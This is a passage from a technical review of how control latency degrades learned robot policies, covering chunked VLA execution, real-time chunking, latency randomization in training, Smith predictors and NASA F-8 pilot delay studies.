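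The formula also accounts for the case in which a robot with latency outperformed one without. Under continuous execution with a latency of one step, staleness falls from 2 steps to 1, so the factor is $1 - 0.33/2 = 0.835$. A plate moving at 0.125 m/s then resembles one moving at about 0.104 m/s. Interpolating between the success rates without latency at 0.1 m/s (71.5%) and 0.125 m/s (51.5%) gives 68%, close to the measured 70.0%.

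To test the formula, Wen and colleagues fitted it to results at 0, 100 and 200 ms and used the fit to predict those at 50, 150 and 250 ms. The root-mean-square error for π0.5 was 5.7 percentage points overall and 4.8 in the set-down task. Chance variation between attempts would produce an error of about 4.0 points even if the formula were exact. The error grew from 4.2 points at 50 ms to 7.0 at 250 ms. The overall error for MolmoAct2 was 7.8 points.

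An engineer can use these predictions to choose a schedule for a given computer and network. From a small set of measurements, the formula predicted 92.3% success for π0.5 in the set-down task with a nearby server, a target speed of 0.075 m/s and continuous execution, and the measured rate was 95.0%. For a distant server with a latency of 218 ms, the recommended schedule was lazy execution, with a predicted success rate of 46.1% and a measured rate of 41.5%.

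The formula fails for GR00T N1.7. In the set-down task, the best fit is $a = -1.00$ and $b = 3.65$, which gives a factor of zero for lazy execution at 100 ms, as if latency had stopped the plate. Even without latency, GR00T did worse with an almost motionless plate than with the fastest one because it is sensitive to starting positions. Its success therefore does not fall steadily with target speed, so scaling the speed cannot represent the effect of delay.

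The formula also cannot predict π0.5's performance loss at 250 ms with almost motionless targets, because multiplying a speed near zero by 1.5 or 2 still gives a speed near zero.

### When a chunk runs out

Xie and colleagues injected delay into DynamicVLA itself and obtained a curve of a different shape. Their policy predicts 20 actions at a time, which last 0.8 seconds at 25 Hz, and one inference takes about 6 steps. The policy runs inference continuously and skips outdated actions. It succeeded in 30.3% of attempts with neither measure, 39.7% with continuous inference alone, 36.1% with skipping alone and 47.1% with both.

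If $m$ is the normal inference time in steps and $J$ the added delay, each chunk arrives $m+J$ steps after its image. The robot skips that many actions, and the remaining $20-(m+J)$ must last until the next chunk, which takes another $m+J$ steps. The robot therefore never has to stop as long as

$$20 \ge 2(m+J).$$

With $m = 6$, this holds up to $J = 4$. Xie and colleagues tested both sides of the limit:

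| Added delay | Actions left per chunk | Steps until the next chunk | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps (80 ms) | 12 | 8 | 47.06% |
| 4 steps (160 ms) | 10 | 10 | 47.06% |
| 6 steps (240 ms) | 8 | 12 | 44.44% |
| 8 steps (320 ms) | 6 | 14 | 41.94% |

Success starts to fall where the robot runs out of actions. The bend in this curve therefore reflects the chunk length and may be unrelated to a delay margin. A designer could move the bend by predicting more actions. If each success rate comes from 1,800 attempts, as in the main benchmark, the first drop of 2.6 points could be chance, but the total drop of 5.1 points is hard to explain by chance.

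More surprisingly, the success rate stays the same to the second decimal place between no added delay and $J = 4$, although average staleness rises by 240 ms, from 8.5 to 14.5 steps. In *VLALagBench*, smaller increases in staleness clearly hurt π0.5. DynamicVLA may tolerate the delay better because it receives two images taken 80 ms apart, from which it can infer an object's speed, and because it learned from demonstrations of aiming ahead of moving objects. Without the earlier image, its success rate fell to 38.2%. But the test also averages over many kinds of task, which could hide losses in precise tasks.

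### When success hides lost time

A success rate that stays flat as delay increases can also reflect a task that tolerates delay. In the *vla.cpp* study, Nguyen and colleagues delayed each chunk of actions from GR00T N1.7 by 0 to 2,000 ms before it reached ALOHA, a two-armed robot. The robot succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts at every delay. The average number of actions per attempt stayed between 91 and 100, with no upward trend.

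The robot worked synchronously in an almost static scene, so the delay mainly made attempts take longer, and Nguyen and colleagues left waiting time out of the action count. If, for example, the robot used eight actions from each chunk, an attempt of 92 actions would need twelve chunks, and a 2-second delay would add 24 seconds of standing still. Neither the success rate nor the action count would reflect that added time. Ten attempts per delay are also too few to detect a moderate drop in the success rate, since even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 72%.

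A second experiment in the same study measured the lost time while SmolVLA controlled an industrial arm that put a cup into a basket. The policy ran on four different computers, with round-trip latencies from 111 to 3,653 ms. The arm carried out each chunk of 25 actions at 20 Hz, or in 1.25 seconds, then waited for the next chunk. From the fastest to the slowest computer, the share of time spent waiting rose from 8% to 73%, and the average rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0 actions per second. The arm succeeded in 12 to 15 of 20 trials on each computer, with no clear trend. All 27 failures occurred when the arm released the cup, a step that seems to have been difficult for the policy at any latency.

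### Joining successive chunks

Keeping the robot moving while it computes the next chunk of actions can cause a jump where the two chunks meet. Suppose the old chunk steers the hand over an obstacle, and the new one, computed from a later image, steers it underneath. Both plans are valid, but switching between them halfway causes a violent jerk, and averaging them sends the hand towards the obstacle. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), one of several later attempts to remove these jumps, notes that they also occur under synchronous execution but that asynchronous execution makes them worse.

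*Real-time chunking*, a method by Black and colleagues, makes the new chunk continue the old one. While the policy computes the new chunk, the robot carries out the next $L$ actions of the old one. The method fixes these actions at the start of the new chunk and generates the rest to fit, much like filling in a missing part of a picture to match the rest.

Fixing only these actions is often not enough to keep the policy to the same strategy, especially if $L$ is small. The method therefore also uses the remaining old actions as a guide, with a weight that falls the further ahead they lie. For action $i$ of the new chunk, counted from zero, the weight is

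$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < L \\[2pt] c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & L \le i < K-H \\[6pt] 0 & i \ge K-H \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{K-H-i}{K-H-L+1}.$$

With a chunk of 16 actions, a latency of 4 steps and an execution horizon of 5, the first four actions have a weight of 1. The weight then drops to 0.71 for the fifth action, 0.19 for the eighth and 0.01 for the eleventh. The last five have no counterpart in the old chunk, so the policy generates them freely.

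The method needs no retraining and works with policies that start from random numbers and refine them into actions over several steps. At each step, it estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and nudges the result towards the old actions according to their weights. As with DynamicVLA, the chunk has to be long enough. The constraint is $L \le H \le K - L$, so $K$ must be at least $2L$. Real delays fluctuate, which *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) also observes of its own controller, so Black and colleagues plan for the longest of the last ten delays.

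Black and colleagues first tested real-time chunking in a two-dimensional simulator with 12 tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing. The policies control forces, so a robot cannot simply hold its position while it waits. They varied the delay from 0 to 4 steps, the maximum for a chunk of eight actions, and ran 2,048 attempts per data point. Success fell least with real-time chunking as delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks did badly even without delay, as the obstacle example suggests.

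The experimenters then ran π0.5 on a real two-armed robot in six household tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. The robot acted at 50 Hz, with 50 actions per chunk. Baseline latency was about 6 steps (120 ms), to which they added 100 or 200 ms. They measured throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time taken, so waiting lowered the score.

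Real-time chunking lost no throughput at either added delay, while synchronous execution lost throughput in proportion to the delay. Averaging chunks caused oscillations strong enough to trigger the robot's protective stop at both added delays. The method for joining chunks caused this failure, since the same policy ran without trouble at the same delays under real-time chunking.

Waiting alone explains much of the loss under synchronous inference. The robot moved for 500 ms per chunk and paused for roughly 90 ms with no added delay and 290 ms with the largest added delay, so the longer pause lowered its rate of action by about a quarter. But pauses also caused mistakes. Even with waiting time excluded, the robot finished tasks sooner under real-time chunking. It also lit the candle more reliably, in the only task that allowed no second try.

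The extra calculations increased inference time from 76 ms to 97 ms in Black and colleagues' measurements. *Same Path, Less Time* found an increase of 79% in its own implementation and therefore gave real-time chunking a latency of six steps instead of three. With that latency, real-time chunking completed 5.56 tasks per 1,000 control steps, slightly fewer than the 5.99 completed with plain asynchronous execution. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra calculations by simulating the delay during training.

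Smoothing the transitions between planned actions does not make the observations behind them more recent. On DynamicVLA's benchmark of moving objects, real-time chunking reduced jerk but barely changed the success rate, which was 39.8% compared with 39.7% for plain asynchronous execution without skipping. In *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used the two-dimensional simulator to separate the effects of the time between updates and the number of actions fixed in advance, which usually increase together. Longer gaps between updates lowered success considerably, while fixing more actions had a relatively small effect.

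## What training with delay changes

A policy trained without delay usually performs best without it, so its degradation curve starts at its highest point. A policy trained with delay learns to compensate for late observations or actions. This can cause errors when the delay is shorter than in training, so the curve may not start at its highest point. The test then measures how well the policy performs when the delay in the loop differs from the delay in training.

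### Adding recent commands to the input

The paddle on its rail overshot the ball because the policy's input did not include the moves still under way. Suppose the policy also receives its last two commands. It adds the moves they will cause to the observed position and applies the old rule to the sum, moving 10 cm towards the crossing point at 60 cm unless the sum is already 60 cm. This table shows where the paddle goes with the two-step delay that the rule assumes, and with none:

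| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, two-step delay (cm) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Position, no delay (cm) | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

With the delay, the paddle reaches the crossing point and stays there. Without the delay, the last two commands have already moved the paddle, so the rule counts those moves twice. The paddle first stops short at 50 cm, then repeatedly leaves the target and comes back.

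Under a fixed delay of $d$ steps, the combined input is

$$\bar s_t = (s_{t-d},\; a_{t-d},\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Adding the commands sent during the delay to the policy's input restores the Markov property but enlarges the input. For a humanoid robot with 29 joint commands per step, a three-step delay adds 87 numbers.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps in *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies for four simulated walking and running robots separately at each delay, so their results form retrained curves. Their learning algorithms also train a *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward. The robot does not need the critic after training, so the critic can learn from the true current state, which a simulator or a log of past runs can supply. Scores are percentages of what a standard algorithm achieves without delay:

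| Policy's input | Critic's input | 1 step | 4 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old state | Old state | 40.3 | 5.3 | −0.7 |
| Old state | Current state | 92.9 | 73.5 | 32.3 |
| Old state and recent commands | Same as policy | 75.1 | 51.4 | 27.0 |
| Old state and recent commands | Current state | 92.8 | 78.0 | 64.7 |
| Predicted current state | Current state | 101.5 | 92.2 | 73.0 |

The method in the third row satisfies the Markov property yet does poorly at long delays. Restoring the property makes a good policy possible, but the algorithm still has to find that policy. Giving the critic undelayed information helped a great deal with this.

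The list of commands also has to match the delay. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026) ensures this by executing commands a fixed interval after the observation, in both training and testing, and by including the action in progress in the policy's input.

### Predicting the present

Instead of leaving the network to work out the effect of pending commands, a designer can calculate it with a model of the plant. The classical method is the *Smith predictor*, which O. J. M. Smith published in 1957:

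1. Design a controller for the plant as if there were no delay.
2. While the controller runs, send its commands to two copies of a plant model. One responds at once, with output $y_0$, and the other after the assumed delay, with output $y_n$.
3. Subtract $y_n$ from the real measurement $y$. The difference is whatever the model failed to predict, such as a gust of wind.
4. Give the controller the immediate prediction plus this correction:

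$$y_f = y_0 + (y - y_n).$$

If the model and the assumed delay are exact, the delay no longer affects the loop's stability. But the plant still responds late, and the controller cannot react to a gust until it appears in a measurement.

Wafi derives a bound on how wrong the assumed delay may be. Take the plant that settles by itself at a rate of 1 per second, with a controller gain of $k = 10$. For this plant, the bound guarantees stability as long as the true delay $T$ and the assumed delay $T_n$ satisfy

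$$|T - T_n| < \frac{1}{k} = 100\ \text{ms}.$$

With $T_n$ set to 500 ms, the loop is therefore stable between 400 and 600 ms. The exact limits follow from the roots of

$$\lambda + 1 + 10\left(1 + e^{-\lambda T} - e^{-0.5\lambda}\right) = 0.$$

The loop is stable up to about 140 ms, unstable from there to 330 ms, and stable again up to 658 ms. Without the predictor, it would be unstable at all delays above 168 ms. A test that increased the delay from zero and stopped at the first failure would report a margin of 140 ms for a controller that works well at 500 ms. For a loop with a predictor, the search should start at the assumed delay and move outward in both directions.

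Wafi also adds a Smith predictor to a neural policy that learned without delay. The policy controls a simulated process that has a sticking valve and takes about 156 seconds to complete 63% of its response. Without the predictor, the policy worked at delays below about 20 seconds. On an unstable version of the process, tracking with the predictor was similar at all the delays shown. These simulations, from a 2024 conference paper, cover a limited time. The stability guarantee excludes unstable plants, where small errors can keep growing inside the loop even while the output looks correct.

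Few robots have a model as simple as this one, but a network can learn to make the prediction instead, as in the last row of the table above. Averaged over delays of at least four steps, this approach scored higher than a list of recent commands when the delay was fixed (83.6 against 75.9) and lower when the delay varied (72.5 against 77.0), though these differences are within the standard errors. Its advantage also disappeared when observations were large, probably because there was more to predict.

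In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026), the controller of a remotely operated robot adds learned corrections to a learned prediction. At delays of 170 to 210 ms, its average tracking error was 3.6 cm, compared with 9.9 cm for a competing method.

### Randomizing the latency

*Latency randomization* requires neither a list of commands nor a model. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws a delay $d$ from a chosen range $D$ and usually keeps it until the episode ends. The learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest average return over all these delays:

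$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{d\sim D}\left[J(\pi, d)\right].$$

Alves Neto notes that this usually takes more training data and that the designer has to choose the range carefully.

The robot hand that moves towards its target at a speed of $kx$ illustrates the compromise. It avoids overshoot only if $kT$ is at most 0.37, so the gain can be as high as 18 per second at a delay of 20 ms, but only 3.7 per second at 100 ms. A policy that has to avoid overshoot at both delays, and cannot detect which one applies, must use the lower gain and will be slow at 20 ms.

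### A humanoid that catches best with a delay

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026) used latency randomization to train a humanoid robot to catch thrown boxes. Their paper, *Reflex: Visually Grounded Reactive Humanoid Control*, is unrelated to the *Reflex* paper on VLA models. A box reaches the robot in about a second, and the robot has to step into its path, catch it between its forearms and chest, and hold on to it.

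Training has three stages. In the first, a policy learns to catch a box using the box's position and velocity from the simulator. In the second, an encoder compresses the box data into eight numbers, and a controller turns these into joint commands 50 times a second. The simulator delays the box data by one to three control steps (20 to 60 ms), with the delay drawn once per episode. In the third, the controller stays fixed while a vision network learns to produce the same eight numbers from camera images.

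The researchers then delayed the camera images in simulation and compared this system with one whose controller had trained without random latency. Each success rate comes from 640 throws:

| Added delay | With randomization | Without | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 88.4% | 80.8% | 7.6 |
| 20 ms | 87.2% | 79.1% | 8.1 |
| 40 ms | 83.0% | 71.7% | 11.3 |
| 60 ms | 72.7% | 65.8% | 6.9 |
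| 80 ms | 60.9% | 50.8% | 10.1 |
| 120 ms | 32.3% | 27.0% | 5.3 |
| 160 ms | 19.7% | 11.1% | 8.6 |

Randomization raised the whole curve by 5 to 11 points but hardly changed how early it falls. At 60 ms, retention is 82% with randomization and 81% without. By linear interpolation, it drops below 80% at about 63 ms with randomization and 62 ms without. At 120 ms, both systems miss about seven boxes in ten.

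The advantage already appears at zero added delay, perhaps partly because this condition still includes some delay. The vision network learned to reproduce the eight numbers for a box observation 40 ms old, so the controller acts on old information even when the images are current.

To test the controller without the vision network, Jia and colleagues gave it box data directly from the simulator. The controller trained with random latency caught 82.7% of the boxes with no delay, 88.3% at 40 ms, 91.9% at 60 ms and 76.4% at 120 ms. The one trained without delay did best at zero, with 84.5%. The latency-trained controller apparently aims ahead of the position it receives, by an amount that suits its training delays, and so aims too far ahead when the data are current. Its input includes the age of the observation, but an age of zero never occurred in training, where the delay was at least 20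 ms.

For a policy trained with delay, retention relative to zero delay is misleading. The controller's score peaks at 60 ms, at 111% of its zero-delay score, and falls to 92% at 120 ms, which looks like a small loss. But the score at 120 ms is only 83% of the peak. A test of such a policy should therefore include the delays used in training and report the peak score as well as the score at zero delay.

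When the total delay rises from 40 to 120 ms, success falls by 12 points in the test with simulator data and by 27 points with camera images. Most of the 15-point difference comes from the vision network, which never trained on delayed images. Randomizing latency for another part of the system did not make this network less sensitive to delay.

All of these comparisons use one training run per condition. Six controllers trained by the same method with different random seeds caught between 81.6% and 91.7% of the boxes at the reference setting, a spread about as large as the benefit attributed to randomization. The advantage appears at seven different delays, but it could still come from the random seed because the same two controllers produced all seven results. The peak at 60 ms is 9 points above the score at zero delay, more than the 6 points by which repeated tests of one condition can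 differ, but another training run might peak elsewhere.

The range of delays used in training may also have been too short for the real robot. An earlier version of the system, which used a separate object detector, had a median latency of 69 ms from camera to controller, not counting the motors, and 5% of measurements exceeded 90 ms.

### When random latency is not enough

An earlier attempt at latency randomization made a controller worse. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Missile Autopilot Design*, Cortez, Peter and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to move a simulated missile's fins to make it follow commanded accelerations. The policy acts 1,000 times a second. After the policy met all its targets without latency, they continued training it with a random delay in each episode, trying maximum delays of 1, 3, 5 and 10 ms.

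Only the run with a maximum latency of 5 ms converged. The resulting policy tracked commands less accurately than the original without latency, and its fin movements were less steady. At latencies up to 40 ms, its tracking error was never smaller than the original's. The same procedure did work for other kinds of uncertainty. Training with errors in the estimated speed and altitude reduced the tracking error in 60% of test conditions, and training with errors in the aerodynamic model reduced it in 62%.

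Oddly, training failed with maximum delays of 1 and 3 ms but not with 5 ms, which suggests that the training procedure itself was unreliable. When Cortez and colleagues repeated the original training nine times without any latency, none of the policies met all the targets. Most of the latencies in the final test were also far outside the 5 ms training range. These results therefore do not show that training for latency is impossible.

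Sandha, Garcia and colleagues (2020) explain more generally why random latency can hamper learning. If the delay varies and the policy's input does not include it, the same observation and action lead to different results, which makes the estimates of future reward noisy. In *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays*, they address this with *time-in-state* training, which randomizes the timing and also gives the policy measurements of its execution latency and the interval between sensor readings.

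They tested this on a model car that follows a track using camera images. In simulation, the latency varied between 10 and 120 ms from one episode to the next. They then trained three policies with each method and ran them on a real track, 24 attempts per latency:

| Latency | Laps completed, latency in input | Laps completed, latency not in input |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| 60 ms | 17 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
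| 100 ms | 13 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

The difference at either of the longer latencies alone could be due to chance, but the combined counts, 30 of 48 and 18 of 48, are harder to explain by chance. The extra input may help by letting the policy slow the car as latency rises. With latency in the input, the average speed fell from 1.50 m/s at 20 ms to 1.40 m/s at 100 ms, and the car slowed down mainly in curves. Without it, the average speed stayed at about 1.45 m/s.

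A network with memory could in principle infer the delay from the effects of its own actions. On a simulated running robot, memory raised the best training reward from 857 to 974 when the network did not receive the latency as an input. Giving the latency to a network without memory raised the reward to 1,199, and using both gave 1,278.

Randomization without this input can still be much better than none. Sandha and colleagues' policies for the running robot failed at latencies of about 8 ms and above when trained without varied timing. They also cite an earlier robot-arm experiment in which leaving out random delays during training cut success on the real arm from 89% to 29%.

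### The cost at short delays

Preparing for a long delay can make a controller sluggish when the delay is short. In *Unmanned aerial vehicle pitch control under delay using deep reinforcement learning*, Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor (2021) trained networks in simulation with different assumed delays, then used them to control the pitch of a real drone in a wind tunnel. Networks trained with short delays tended to make the drone's pitch fluctuate. Those trained with longer delays were more cautious and did not cause oscillation, but under some conditions the drone settled at the wrong angle. This error came from friction that the simulator did not include, which a cautious controller may push too weakly to overcome.

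On the humanoid, the cost at zero delay with simulator data was only about 2 points, well within the variation between repeated tests.

*When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026) trained a policy on a related task, receiving objects from a partner that may start moving late. Further training with random start delays more than tripled the success rate with partners that started later than any in training, and did not lower it when there was no delay. After the same amount of further training without delays, the policy succeeded only about 30% of the time when the partner started a second late, so the improvement came from the delays and not the extra training. But a partner's late start does not slow the robot's own feedback, so this result may not carry over to latency in the control loop.

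The loss in performance also depends on whether the range of training delays includes zero. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) trained policies to continue from the actions of an earlier chunk. Training at a single delay made performance worse at other delays. When delays were drawn at random from a range that excluded zero, the policies failed almost completely, because in testing they had to generate their first actions without the guidance they had always received in training.

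### Fine-tuning large policies under latency

Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act While Waiting*, combine these remedies with reinforcement learning on the robot itself. They leave the VLA model unchanged and train a small second policy to steer it. The VLA model normally turns random numbers into actions, and the small policy chooses numbers to replace the random ones. The small policy's input includes the actions the robot will carry out during inference, as in the paddle example.

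The small policy also receives a second, newer observation. It can wait for this observation because the VLA model processes images and language first and uses the random numbers only afterward. On the real robot, a full inference takes ten control steps at 60 Hz (167 ms), and the second observation arrives three steps (50 ms) after the first.

On a two-armed robot, the method raised success from about 40% to nearly 100% within 100 to 125 training episodes in three tasks: plugging in a power connector, putting a shoe in a bag and repositioning a bag. Without the second observation, it did about as well on the first two tasks but failed to reach a high success rate on repositioning the bag.

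In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) have the VLA model propose several chunks of actions from an old observation. Just before execution, a small, fast policy adjusts each chunk using the latest observation, and a critic picks the best one. The team tested this on four real-world tasks with moving objects, such as balancing a ball on a plate, and in three of them added 100 ms of delay to the model's own 67 ms. With at most ten minutes of robot data per task, average success rose from 12.5 to 29 out of 30. Reinforcement learning with real-time chunking but without the fast adjustments reached 25.

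Both papers also vary the delay in simulation, training a new policy for each delay. Dong and colleagues report that success stays stable as the delay grows, and Zhu and colleagues report a slower decline than with a simpler method. Because the policies are retrained for each delay, these results don't show how a finished policy would respond to an unexpected extra 50 ms.

For a policy with a slow and a fast part, the result of a delay test would also depend on where the experimenter adds the delay. In Dong and colleagues' simulations, the VLA model's proposals are four steps late, but the policy that adjusts them has no delay. Slowing only the VLA model leaves this fast correction intact, whereas a delay in the camera or the motors affects both parts.

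## What a steep collapse shows about stability margins

Where delay enters a loop also matters when the controller is a person. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, test pilots of the space shuttle and the F-16 ran into *pilot-induced oscillations*, in which the aircraft responds late to a correction, so the pilot corrects too much and then has to reverse. Engineers saw delay in the new digital flight controls as one cause. *Effect of Time Delay on Flying Qualities* (Smith and Sarrafian, 1986) relates most handling problems of modern electronic flight controls to added delay.

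### Pilots with a selectable delay

NASA then deliberately added delay to an F-8 fighter in which a computer had replaced the mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces. *In-Flight Evaluation of Pure Time Delays in Pitch and Roll* (Berry, 1985) describes the flights. The surfaces already moved about 130 ms after the stick, and the pilot could add another 20, 60, 100, 140 or 200 ms, separately for pitch (nose up or down) and roll. On 16 flights, four pilots made 170 evaluations, each covering one landing approach or one formation maneuver. They rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (control will be lost).

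Most of the roll handling ratings worsened at a roughly constant rate as delay grew, and the rate depended on the task. It was lowest for an ordinary landing on a wide runway, higher when the pilot had to approach along the runway's edge, swerve to the center and touch down at a marker, and higher still in formation flight. It was highest for landing in turbulence, because side gusts kept pushing the aircraft off the centerline. Turbulence made little difference in pitch.

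Phase margin may explain these slopes, because a delay reduces it more when the crossover frequency is higher. At a crossover of 3 radians per second, each extra 20 ms of delay reduces the phase margin by 3.4°, and at 6 radians per second the reduction is twice as large. A demanding task makes the pilot correct harder, which raises the crossover. After a landing with 60 ms of added delay, one pilot said that a gust near the ground had driven his gains up and the aircraft had begun to roll from side to side. In formation flight with 140 ms added, the pilot could avoid the oscillation only by abandoning the task. An instability of the feedback loop should behave this way, because the pilot's corrections sustain it.

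In *Handling Qualities Effects of Display Latency*, King also treats the pilot as a controller with a crossover frequency. He uses such a model to predict the effect of cockpit display lags of 70 to 400 ms on the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors.

NASA's engineers added the delay to the stick signal, before the computer combines that signal with feedback from the motion sensors. The aircraft's automatic damping therefore kept its stability margins, and the test measured only the outer loop through the pilot. In *Piloted simulator study of allowable time delay in pitch flight control system*, Grantham, Smith and colleagues report 137 simulated flights of an unstable transport aircraft, in which the loss of handling quality depended strongly on which part of the control system caused the delay. They recommend a separate limit for each source of delay.

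The F-8 pilots knew which delay they had selected and usually started at zero and increased it, so their expectations may have influenced the ratings. Berry answers that they were experienced test pilots, that none knew the others' ratings, and that repeated evaluations agreed well. Pilots can also become more cautious when they notice a delay, which a frozen policy without memory cannot do. A rating also reflects effort, so it can worsen long before the aircraft fails to land, while a success rate changes only when attempts start to fail.

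### Learned policies that fall

*RobustRLlib* shows how much performance a learned policy can lose at a short delay. Chen and colleagues delayed the actions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by one or two 8 ms control steps, chosen at random for each episode. They tested their strongest online and offline methods. The online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, trains a policy against a second network that distorts its observations. The offline method, RORL, learns from recorded runs and penalizes a policy for reacting very differently to nearly identical states. An average delay of 12 ms cut the scores by about two thirds. Chen and colleagues explain that a late action during a balancing gait causes a fall, not just slower movement.

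The second robot is a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that acts 50 times a second. The two policies with the highest scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their actions were delayed by 20 to 80 ms. The score is the average return under five conditions outside the training ranges, such as a slippery floor, heavier limbs and an 80 ms delay. Only one of the five involves delay, so a policy can score well overall and still fall often when its actions are late.

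Neither result is a full degradation curve. The Hopper result covers one range of delays and the survival rate pools several ranges, so they show a large loss but not the delay at which it begins.

### The argument from collapse to margin

A large loss at a short delay suggests that the policy has a thin stability margin and is unsafe to deploy. The argument has four steps:

1. Near a steady motion, added delay uses up the loop's phase margin.
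2. The measured drop in performance marks the delay at which the loop loses stability.
3. A loop with a small delay margin also tolerates little of anything else the simulator leaves out, such as slow motors.
4. The latency of the deployed robot can reach the range where the drop occurs.

The claim about phase margin is the best supported. For small deviations from an equilibrium, it follows from how delay shifts the phase of a sinusoid, and it holds for any smooth policy. A hopping robot has no resting state, but an engineer can still check whether a small deviation grows or shrinks from one hop to the next, and delay affects the result.

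The claim can also be tested. If 12 ms used up a phase margin of 30° to 90°, Hopper's loop would have to cross over at 7 to 21 Hz, and recordings of its joints should show a tremor in that range before the fall. Scores alone do not show whether the robot trembled or just misplaced its foot.

Whether a deployed policy faces delays long enough to cause a collapse depends on the robot. The Hopper policies lost most of their score at a delay shorter than the latency of any real robot described earlier. A drop at 400 ms would matter little on the assembly arm, which has 40 ms of latency, but a great deal if a distant server ran the policy. The comparison should use total latency, which includes the delay already in the system. On the F-8, 60 ms of added delay brought the total between stick and control surface to about 190 ms, not counting the pilot's reaction time.

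### Collapse without a loss of stability

A drop in performance under delay does not necessarily mean that the control loop has lost stability, because delay can lower performance in other ways. A robot may place an object where a moving target used to be, swing at a ball too late, or run out of planned actions before the next chunk arrives. Delay can also give a policy inputs unlike those in its training, such as a late camera image paired with current joint angles. Policies trained with delay can even do worse when the delay is removed, although removing delay cannot reduce phase margin.

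A few late commands can also cause a failure if they come at a critical moment. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) simulates a drone whose conventional controller is supposed to deliver a command every 20 ms. When commands took effect at once, the drone completed four 20-second flights that each included a sudden change of target. The simulation then delayed the commands by measured computing times, and the drone kept its previous command until the new one was ready. One flight failed after 178 commands, of which only 13 were late. The late commands came while the drone was still reacting to the change of target. A stability margin calculated for a constant delay would not predict this failure.

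The steepest collapse occurred with a robot arm among stationary objects. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang et al., 2026) tested how VLA models cope with changes to the robot, such as a bumped camera or miscalibrated motors. A pilot study in the paper delayed every command by one to eight control steps (50 to 400 ms). A 400 ms delay cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. A controller that compensated for the delay solved the tasks under every condition, so the tasks were still possible.

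Cui and colleagues dropped delay from their benchmark. The executor, the software around the policy, can remove the problem without any change to the policy by waiting until the arm has come to rest, taking a new image and planning again. They conclude that a delay test "measures the executor, not the policy".

A simplified version of this arm shows why waiting works. The model plans eight actions per image and the arm carries out all of them, so a delay of eight steps is exactly one chunk. Suppose each chunk covers a fraction $g$ of the distance that remains in the image, and write $e_n$ for the distance when the robot takes image $n$. Without delay,

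$$e_{n+1} = (1-g)\,e_n,$$

which shrinks to zero for any $g$ between 0 and 2. With a delay of one chunk, the arm carries out the plan from the previous image:

$$e_{n+1} = e_n - g\,e_{n-1}.$$

The arm's error shrinks to zero only if $g$ is less than 1. If each chunk covers the whole remaining distance ($g = 1$), an arm that starts 10 cm from its target is off by 10, 10, 0, −10, −10 and 0 cm, then repeats the cycle. If the arm instead waits for each plan and completes it before taking the next image, it reaches the target after one chunk, however long the delay.

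In this simplified loop, the delay makes the system unstable, and waiting restores stability. The delay margin therefore depends on both the policy and the software that executes its actions, so the same policy can have a different margin with a different executor. A balancing robot cannot use waiting as a fix because it cannot safely rest between plans.

### What a small delay margin predicts

A loop with a small delay margin is also sensitive to other lags, because their effects add to that of the delay. Berry models the actuator that moves the F-8's horizontal tail as a lag with a time constant of 80 ms. At 2 radians per second, this lag shifts the phase by 9.1°, almost the same as the 9.2° shift from a pure delay of 80 ms. A policy that barely tolerates the simulated delay is therefore likely to have trouble with a motor slower than the one in the simulator.

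The same reasoning does not extend to changes in gain. Of the runaway loops calculated earlier, the one with $k = 2.5$ tolerates nearly six times as much delay as the one with $k = 20$. Without delay, however, the loop with $k = 2.5$ fails once its push weakens by 20%, while the loop with $k = 20$ keeps control until its push has weakened by almost 90%. A delay test would therefore rank the two loops in the opposite order from a test in which a failing battery weakens the push.

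Cui and colleagues found a similar difference in OpenVLA-OFT. When they made the arm's movements 50% too large or too small, the model still succeeded in about 77% of attempts, averaged over four sets of tasks. The simplified arm behaves the same way. With $g = 1$ and no delay, the error still halves with every chunk if each movement is multiplied by 0.5 or 1.5, while a delay of one chunk makes the arm swing forever.

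*RobustRLlib* provides some evidence that a method robust to one kind of perturbation can also be robust to another. On Hopper, DR-SAC did best under both execution latency and changes to the robot's physics, which included weaker motors and pushes. It had trained with gravity, body size and motor strength varied by up to 10%, but not with delay. ATLA-SA-PPO did best with noisy observations and actions, but not with latency. The two methods use different learning algorithms (SAC and PPO), so the comparison does not show that the varied physics caused DR-SAC's tolerance of delay. On the real pendulum described earlier, controllers trained for a large gain margin failed less often than those trained for a large delay margin.

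A small delay margin shows that a control policy tolerates little added lag. Engineers have to test separately how it handles weak motors, heavy loads or friction.

### A flat curve over an unstable loop

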